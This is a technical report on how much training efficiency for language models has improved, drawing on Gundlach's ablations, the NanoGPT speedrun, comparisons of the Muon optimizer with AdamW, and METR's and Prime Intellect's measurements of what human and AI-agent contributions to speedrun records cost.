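| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

The combined gain is smaller than the separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a transformer with four of the older components at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They attribute the gap to old components doing worse in a modern design than among the parts they were developed with, so that swapping one in alone exaggerates how much its replacement contributed. Speedrun records largely avoid this problem because entrants measure each change on top of all the earlier ones.

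These smaller innovations also barely changed the exponent, from 0.089 with the older components to 0.093 with the newer ones. The formula for $g$ implies that a tenfold increase in compute would raise their combined gain by only about 11 percent. AdamW and SGD also scaled similarly, although training with SGD was less stable.

Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360× between 2012 and 2023. The switch to transformers and the better division of compute contribute a factor of about 1,300, or 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

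The total is much less certain than the experiments behind it. The largest runs used around $10^{17}$ operations, and the 2023 budget is 130,000 times larger. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, the total would range from 485× to 35,860×. Gundlach and colleagues gave it as 6,930× in the ICML version of their paper. Researchers have also put far less work into scaling LSTMs than transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust, since it held for every change to the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

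If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same methods, each trained with more compute than the last, improves by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs. The same series shows no annual improvement over ordinary transformers, because its gain over them stays at 2×. This effect may account for some of the 2.8× a year estimated from published papers, since later models used more compute and so benefited more from the transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

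### The gap between 2019 and 2023

An earlier version of the same analysis gives a total gain of only 155× at a fixed budget of $10^{18}$ operations, which is close to that of a speedrun. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, that is 1.58× a year. Gundlach gets 1.61× a year from the speedrun and calls the agreement suspiciously close. Forethought spreads the same 155× over 2017 to 2025, which gives a halving time of about 13 months, compared with 18 months over Gundlach's 2012 to 2023.

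The two methods no longer agree when they cover the same years. For 2019 to 2023, the experiments imply a gain of 2.85× (1.30× a year), and the speedrun implies 6.77×. Much of the experiments' long-run total comes from the switch to transformers, which happened before 2019.

Gundlach suggests several reasons for the mismatch. Some speedrun innovations may not work on larger models, entrants may have fitted their code too closely to the contest, and his experiments may have missed some innovations. He also points out that progress is erratic, so two methods can disagree over a period as short as four years. Both figures describe small models, so the first reason can explain the mismatch only indirectly. The experiments tested well-known innovations that had proved useful at many sizes, so they would have left out a trick that helps only at GPT-2's size.

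The 6.77× also assumes steady progress, because it was calculated by applying the seven-year rate to those four years rather than measured directly. If the true gain by 2023 was 2.85×, the remaining factor of about 10.5 would have to come from the next three years, at 2.2× a year. That seems too much to attribute to new ideas, because many of the changes behind the fastest early records date from 2021 or before. Dating errors could explain some of the gap, but innovations missing from the experiments probably explain some of it too.

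### The medium track and a model with 1.5 billion parameters

The NanoGPT medium track is a more direct test, because Karpathy's 350-million-parameter baseline took 7.7 times as long to train as his small one. In January 2025, Jordan's scaled-up code was 11.9 times as fast as that baseline, while the small-track record was 14.3 times as fast as the small baseline. By April, entrants had raised the medium-track speedup to 14.2×, compared with about 15× on the small track.

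Most of the gains held when training time increased nearly eightfold, though the larger model benefited slightly less. Retuning the scaled-up code and using the compiler option that only the medium track allows may each explain part of the improvement by April.

Two sizes this close together can't show whether the gains would hold at the scale of a commercial model. If the gain shrinks as a power of compute, extrapolating from the January figures gives a remaining speedup of about 4× with a million times as much compute. By April, three months of tuning on the medium track had raised that estimate to about 10×.

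The speedrun's repository also contains training curves for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Gundlach finds that the gains at this size look similar to those at 124 million parameters, though again slightly larger for the smaller model. He sees no speedrun innovation whose advantage clearly grows with scale, and notes that Jordan expects some not to work on larger models.

As record times fall, the contest also moves further from large-scale training. Gundlach estimates that operations have dropped by a factor of 28 from the baseline, which would mean the record of early 2026 used about $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations. A method whose advantage grows with compute therefore has less chance of winning than it had in 2024.

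### Muon in large models

Muon is the speedrun invention that researchers have tested most thoroughly on larger models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu AI used it to pre-train GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and that DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4. Moonshot AI used a variant to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

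Muon clearly works for trillion-parameter models, but training them with Muon alone doesn't show how much compute it saves. Measuring that would require a second run with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, and developers have little reason to pay to train such a large model twice. Controlled comparisons therefore use much smaller models.

Moonshot did one of these comparisons before training Kimi K2. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot's researchers adapted Muon by adding weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and adjusting the size of the update for each parameter. They used the adapted optimizer to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites Moonshot's result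 as a consistent 2× speedup over AdamW for models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compares Muon with AdamW at five model sizes between 100 million and 4 billion parameters and recommends Muon as a direct replacement.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many reported speedups from new optimizers came from badly tuned baselines. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could double training speed, a gain as large as that claimed for several new optimizers. They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers one setting at a time, on models of up to about 500 million parameters, and extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss and used it to calculate how many more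 tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as efficient as this baseline. The advantage of Muon and similar optimizers fell from 1.3–1.4× at 130 million parameters to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion. The larger Muon model also did no better on standard tests, averaging 66.98 percent against 67.15 for AdamW.

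A gain of 1.1× in tokens may save no time, because these optimizers take longer per step and an overhead close to 10 percent would cancel the gain. Wen and colleagues leave this extra time out of their speedups, citing earlier work that puts it at under 10 percent of a step with careful programming.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison at similar sizes, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With their rules for adjusting the settings, Muon was about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. When they left the settings unadjusted, Muon's advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

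Weight decay probably explains much of the difference. In the usual implementation, it shrinks the weights at each step by the learning rate times a fixed coefficient. Wider AdamW models need lower learning rates, so the shrinking weakens as the model grows. Muon's best learning rate is about the same at any width in most layers, so keeping the same coefficient shrinks a large model's weights too much. Qiu and colleagues found that the shrinking at each step should be inversely proportional to width. Wen and colleagues had concluded from their smaller models that the learning rate was the only Muon setting that needed retuning with size. They checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW.

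Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2 percent change in loss can correspond to a 40 percent change in estimated compute, so a slightly wrong setting can hide a 1.4× advantage.

A follow-up by some of the researchers from the 2025 benchmark supports this explanation. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, replaced weight decay with a method called Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. If $u_t$ is the update that Muon or Adam proposes, $\eta_t$ the learning rate and $R$ the initial size of the matrix $W$, each step is

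$$W_{t+1} = R \cdot \text{Normalize}\big(W_t - \eta_t R \cdot \text{Normalize}(u_t)\big)$$

$\text{Normalize}$ divides a matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The learning rate then sets how far the direction of the weights can turn in one step, so it needs less adjustment between model sizes. When the researchers varied the model's width or depth, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 to 4 under ordinary weight decay.

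At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again about 10 percent more efficient than AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent more efficient, and that advantage grew with longer training. The researchers also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 159 billion tokens, and its final loss was 0.04 lower than the AdamW version's. By the rule of thumb from Qiu and colleagues, this could mean a compute saving of tens of percent. But they chose the settings for both runs by hand, and one run of each is weak evidence for a precise number.

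Hyperball also shows that a contest on small models can miss an improvement. On the NanoGPT track that counts steps instead of time, tuned Muon and Muon with Hyperball both needed 3,325 steps, with final losses of 3.2790 and 3.2782. An entrant who tried Hyperball with Muon there would have had little reason to keep it. With Adam, Hyperball reduced the number of steps from 5,625 to 4,875 even at that model size.

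### Muon's cost in time and after fine-tuning

Speedruns are scored by time, but the comparisons above measure tokens or operations. For a square matrix of width $d$, Muon's five rounds of matrix multiplication take about $30d^3$ operations, and the rest of a training step on $B$ tokens takes about $6d^2B$. Muon thus increases the number of operations by a fraction $5d/B$, which is 0.7 percent for GPT-2's width of 768 and batches of half a million tokens. This fraction grows with width, but developers usually train wider models with larger batches, which reduces it.

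Muon's measured overhead can be much higher. In the small models tested in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, the standard version of Muon took up more than half of the training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on four image-generation models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. At every size, Muon had a lower loss after the same number of steps, and a measure of image quality was 13 to 19 percent better. But AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time, so Muon's overhead offset some or all of its advantage. The comparison doesn't show which optimizer would finish first, because Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can change late in training, when the learning rate falls.

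A lower pre-training loss may also not make the finished model better. After pre-training, companies usually fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that models pre-trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than models pre-trained with Muon if the pre-training had used enough text. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. This is a more serious objection to Muon than the shrinking speedup of 2025, because better tuning for pre-training loss may not remove it.

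For pre-training alone, the evidence now favours a roughly constant gain from Muon of 1.2 to 1.4× at around a billion parameters, provided that developers adjust the settings to model size. This is far less than the doubling in Moonshot's study, but Muon clearly helps with more than one small model. How much it saves in a model as large as Kimi K2 remains unknown.

### Contests that reward changes that transfer

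In Karpathy's nanochat competition, contestants try to train a model that matches the largest GPT-2 in the shortest time on eight H100s. His rules require each change to work for models with different numbers of layers, so entrants can't win with a setting that suits only the model on the leaderboard. An early run by Karpathy took 3.04 hours, and 8-bit arithmetic helped cut the time to 2.91 hours.

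Even a modest range of depths can cover a wide range of compute. If a model's width grows in proportion to its depth, doubling the depth gives it about eight times as many parameters. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the parameters, training takes about 64 times as many operations. But the rule makes experiments more expensive, and an entrant who can afford only small models still can't tell whether a change will help in a model a thousand times larger. The rule could also exclude a method that does worse at small depths but would do better at sizes nobody in the contest can train.

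NanoGPT Slowrun fixes the amount of training data but does not limit training time, so a faster attention routine or an 8-bit output layer has no direct value. Entrants can instead use a larger model, train on the same text many times, or combine the predictions of several models, all of which would be far too slow for the NanoGPT speedrun. They also have to prevent the model from memorising the text, which is hardly a concern in the speedrun, where the model reads most of the text only once.

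A developer who has plenty of computing power but is running out of good text might learn more from Slowrun than from the speedrun, even though both use small models. Progress in Slowrun would mean a lower loss from the same text, or less text needed for the same loss, so it can't be added to the speedrun's annual rate.

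## The effort behind the records, and the part played by AI agents

How fast a contest's record falls each year depends on how much work people put in as well as how much each hour achieves. If twice as many people joined the NanoGPT speedrun, the record could fall faster even if good ideas were no easier to find. Since 2025, some of the work has come from AI agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs experiments and decides what to try next.

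### What a gain of 1 percent costs

For its July 2026 note, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the first 82 records between them. The contributors estimated how long six of those records had taken to achieve.

| Record | Gain | Hours | Hours per 1% | Where most of the time went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 | Looking for an idea |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 | Tuning a method from a paper |
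| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 | Tuning a one-line change |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 | Reading papers and testing settings |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 | Reworking and tuning an old idea |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 | Trying about 30 ideas, most of which failed |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14.5 | |

For the other records, METR had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes, discussions and timing logs and estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1 percent. For the six records from the interviews, the model's total was 37 percent below the contributors' own, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours per 1 percent, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR based the assumed wage on a junior AI researcher's salary of $300,000 a year.

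With this correction, the records from May 2024 to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000. That is less than a year of full-time work for one person. Up to record 19, a gain of 1 percent cost about $200, because entrants were mostly applying published methods.

METR estimates that reaching record 19 took about $50,000 of cumulative effort, which is roughly 330 hours over seven and a half months, or 44 hours a month. People spent the other 1,320 hours over the next 15 months, at 88 hours a month. Monthly effort roughly doubled, but progress slowed from 68× to 2× a year because the effort needed for a 1 percent gain rose more than twelvefold.

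At 88 hours a month, contestants put in about 1,050 hours a year. If each 1 percent gain takes 16 hours, that is enough for 66 successive gains, which compound to a speedup of 1.9× a year. With twice the hours and the same number of hours per gain, the rate would be 3.8×. Someone who saw only the record times might mistake the effect of the extra hours for more productive research.

### Whether gains get harder to find

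To describe how the cost of progress changes, METR uses an equation from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R\,A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the speed of the training code, so it doubles when the record time halves. $\dot{A}/A$ is its proportional growth rate, $R$ is the research effort per unit of time, and $\beta$ describes how much harder improvement becomes as the code gets faster.

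A small proportional gain $x$ takes a time of $x/(R\,A^{-\beta})$. Multiplying this by $R$ gives the total effort:

$$\text{effort for a gain of } x = x\,A^{\beta}$$

Each doubling of speed therefore multiplies the hours of work needed for the next 1 percent gain by $2^{\beta}$. A gain that took 16 hours when the record was 3 minutes would take 32 hours at 1.5 minutes if $\beta$ were 1, and still 16 hours if $\beta$ were 0. METR found that the hours needed stayed roughly the same over this range, so $\beta$ is close to 0. Constant effort would then produce a roughly constant annual rate of improvement, whereas with a positive $\beta$ contestants would have to put in more and more hours to keep up the pace.

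METR doubts that the cost would stay stable over a wider range, and one doubling is too little to determine $\beta$ precisely. If the cost rose by 40 percent over that doubling and METR's rough estimates missed it, $\beta$ would be about 0.5, and a tenfold increase in speed would triple the cost of each gain. The estimate also depends on leaving out the early records. Fitting the equation to the average costs before and after record 19 gives a $\beta$ of about 1.4. METR has a good reason to exclude the cheap early gains, because their cost omits most of the research behind them, but later entrants also use published research.

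Opus 4.6's estimates are weak evidence that the effort behind records has stayed stable, and METR calls that conclusion very weak. The estimates show no trend over time, but they match the contributors' own figures poorly. For record 46, the model estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor remembered 40. If the estimates barely respond to real effort, they could stay flat even as it rose.

The interviews are somewhat better evidence, because both contributors said that improvements had not become quicker to find as they gained experience. Their tools and intuition had improved, but the remaining ideas were harder to find. Stable effort per improvement may therefore result from these two trends happening to cancel out. If so, newcomers would need more and more effort to find each improvement, and so would experienced contributors once their tools and intuition stopped improving.

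### What the hours leave out

Even if the six self-reports are accurate, they are a small sample for correcting 82 records. METR's 95 percent interval for the correction factor is 1.07 to 2.62, which puts the cost of a 1 percent gain between about $1,600 and $3,900. The six reports all cover records between numbers 34 and 58, but METR applies the same correction to the much simpler changes of 2024.

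The six estimates include failed attempts that led up to a record, but leave out more general thinking. In METR's interview table, one contributor reports spending about 500 hours a year thinking and talking about ideas, although METR's main text describes this as several days. Spread over his 18 records, 500 hours adds 28 hours to each, which is more than the average of 24 hours that contributors reported for the six records. If other records took similar extra time, the hours of work per 1 percent would roughly double.

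METR also can't count the people who tried but never set a record. It is somewhat reassured that the top 10 of 38 contributors account for 90 percent of the speedup, which suggests that a few people do most of the work. But all 38 set a record, so the figure is weak evidence about how many others tried.

The effort count also leaves out the hours spent on outside papers, which three of the six records drew on. METR estimates that an invented idea takes about eight times as much effort per 1 percent improvement as an imported one. That ratio partly results from the instructions to Opus 4.6, which was told that inventions probably took substantial time and imported ideas less exploration.

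Computing costs matter much less for human entrants. Each of the two contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPU time across all their records, mostly testing ideas on a single GPU. That is about $280 per record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of work.

### Agents that try to repeat past records

In each of the 19 tasks in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, an agent gets the code of one record and has to match the speed of the next. Some runs include hints, which can be pseudocode, a description in words or a short paper about the improvement. The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

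$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}}$$

$t_i$ is the time of the starting record, $t_{i+1}$ is the time of the next human record, and $t'_{i+1}$ is the agent's time. If people cut the record from 7.2 to 5.0 minutes and the agent reaches 6.1 minutes, it scores 50 percent.

The researchers, from Meta and the University of Edinburgh, tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 6,840 runs. An agent could try 20 versions of the code in each run. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the human speedup on average, and with hints the best agents recovered less than half. The agents generally did worse on later records.

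Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. Rerunning the test on newer models would not give a clean comparison, because they may have memorized the answers from their training data. When METR asked Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 about recent records, both could name improvements such as value embeddings. In a run that started from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". METR did not count these runs as evidence that agents can make discoveries.

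### Records credited to agents

By April 2026 the official list credited agents with a share in four records. In record 32, an agent from Hiverge changed how the program divides work among the GPUs and how some connections between layers operate. In record 60, Intology's Locus contributed a faster routine for calculating the loss, and in record 69, Aster improved memory access. In record 72, Dualverse AI's Station raised the minimum learning rate and added a phase of training on short sequences. Station also found that changing a setting for the length of the attention window had no effect in the compiled code, which people had missed for months.

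In its April note, METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but four is too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. METR classed a third of the records after number 20 as inventions, so four records chosen at random from that period would include no invention about one time in five. A person also shares the credit for each of the four ideas, and METR doesn't know how much that person directed the agent, how many attempts failed or how much computing the agent used. The list therefore shows that agents can help set records, but not how much effort and computing their improvements took.

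### METR's runs of up to $10,000

To measure the cost, METR ran six models as agents, starting from record 78. Each agent had access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on the language model and GPU time. METR then reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times to rule out lucky measurements.

In these reruns, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8's final code was about 1.5 percent faster than record 78, and GPT-5.5's was about 1 percent faster. At METR's rate of $2,500 per 1 percent, a person would be expected to gain about 4 percent for $10,000.

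METR summarises each run as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but it depends heavily on the uncertain cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
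| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Running an agent a second time may not double its gain, even if it beats a person at a budget of $1,000. METR explains this with what it calls an apple-picking model, in which agents can reach only some of the available improvements. They find those quickly, which leaves little for a second run. The measured curves have roughly this shape, with fast early gains followed by much slower ones.

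Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents ran many of these experiments wastefully. Cheaper experiments would let the agents reach the same gains for less money, but METR doubts that cutting this cost would raise the final speedup much.

The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the agents' ideas good enough to merge into the contest code. These ideas accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, which leaves usable improvements of about 0.9 percent for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 percent for GPT-5.5. His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster data loader, which the agent built after studying how long each step took. Opus 4.8's largest useful change saved about 60 steps by giving more of the schedule to the final phase of training on long contexts. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5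 alone produced about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings.

### Agents on the optimizer track

The optimizer track counts the training steps, rather than the time, needed to reach a loss of 3.28. Entrants can change only the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the initial parameters and related settings.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work on this track by two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7. They did about 10,000 training runs, which took some 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs. In May 2026 Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

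The agents depended on people for much of this. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to enforce the rules or restart an agent. In the first session, Claude Code was idle for about 22 hours because it kept stopping to ask for directions, despite instructions to continue on its own. The record-setting recipe also used Contra-Muon, an optimizer that a human entrant had published during the contest. Claude Code found it only after a restart, because neither agent reliably checked for new entries once it was running. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

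Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger test from August 2026, with 153 runs, 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a tuned Muon recipe that needed 3,290 steps. A 2,600-step entry, still awaiting acceptance, served as the human record. To claim a result, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with seeds it couldn't choose. The table shows the best run for some of the models.

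| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

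Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the two strongest models in METR's experiment. They also led when Prime Intellect gave all models the same time, number of experiments or amount of output text. The order of Fable 5 and Opus 5 is less certain, because they were only 35 steps apart after a day and two runs of the same model typically differ by 54. Fable 5 then ran three times as long.

The 17 percent that Fable 5 saved is not comparable with METR's 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8. METR's agents started from a recent record, after most of the easy improvements had been made, whereas Prime Intellect's started from a recipe that people had already beaten by a wide margin. None of Prime Intellect's runs produced a fundamentally new method. The agents mostly found similar ideas, and the best agents were better at testing them.

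The stronger agents repeated borderline experiments, retried ideas that had failed under an older recipe, and removed components that no longer helped. Late in its run, Fable 5 saved 31 steps by testing pairs of changes that each made training worse alone. Prime Intellect deliberately didn't tell the agents that GPU rounding makes even training runs with the same seed differ. Agents discovered this in 42 runs, and several used it to improve their tests. Results vary less within one seed than between seeds, so comparing two recipes on the same seed makes smaller gains detectable.

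Kimi K3 tried to improve Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration, which brings the singular values of an update to between about 0.68 and 1.13. It wrote a small program to search for better coefficients and found a set that brought the values to within 0.1 percent of 1 in exact arithmetic. Training with the new coefficients gave a loss of 3.2890, up from 3.2868 with the original ones. A difference that small in a single run could be noise, but the result gave no reason to use the more accurate version.

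Kimi K3 did this work in Prime Agent, a harness that lets a model keep its own tools and data between experiments. A harness is the software that connects a language model to files, code and GPUs. K3's best result was 2,930 steps with Prime Agent and 2,974 with its developer's harness. *Prime Agent* (2026) compares three models and concludes that the choice of harness has little effect on the final record relative to the noise. The 44-step difference between K3's two results is consistent with that conclusion.

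Intology's NanoGPT-Bench is a test closer to the main contest. It gives agents about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access. According to Prime Intellect, the agents recovered less than 10 percent of the progress humans made in five months.

### What agents change in the record series

In June 2026 Wang (2026) described the entry from Recursive as AI-for-AI work. The entry cut the main record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. This 3 percent gain was about twice what Opus 4.8 achieved in METR's test, and at METR's rate a person would need about 48 hours to match it. Whether agents were cheaper than a person depends on how much computing they used, including on failed attempts.

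The same is happening in other speedruns. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that agents produced the best record in a contest to train models that make predictions from tables of data.

Agents' entries don't make the speedrun a worse measure of software improvement, because whether eight H100s reach the target in 77 seconds with the new code doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a series of records that includes agents' entries can no longer show by itself how fast people improve training methods.

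Agent-credited records account for little of the speedup up to March 2026. People had already made training about 17 times as fast before the first of these records. If each of the four brought an average gain of 1.4 percent, removing them would lower the total speedup from 31× to about 29×, and the annual rate from 6.6× to 6.3×.

These figures cover only the agents named on the official list. Companies built all four specifically for research, and the list doesn't mark entries made with an ordinary coding assistant, so AI may have contributed to more of the 29× than the figures show. On the optimizer track, people and agents also build on each other's published recipes, so a record set by a person can contain an agent's idea.

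Since then the effort behind the record has become harder to estimate. Between June and October 2026 the record time fell from 77.3 to 39.9 seconds, equivalent to 66 successive gains of 1 percent. At 16 hours each, these gains would have taken about 1,050 hours in less than four months, roughly three times the earlier monthly effort. More people may have joined, someone may have found unusually good ideas, or agents may have done much of the work. To distinguish these explanations, entrants would have to report their hours, their computing costs and which work agents did.
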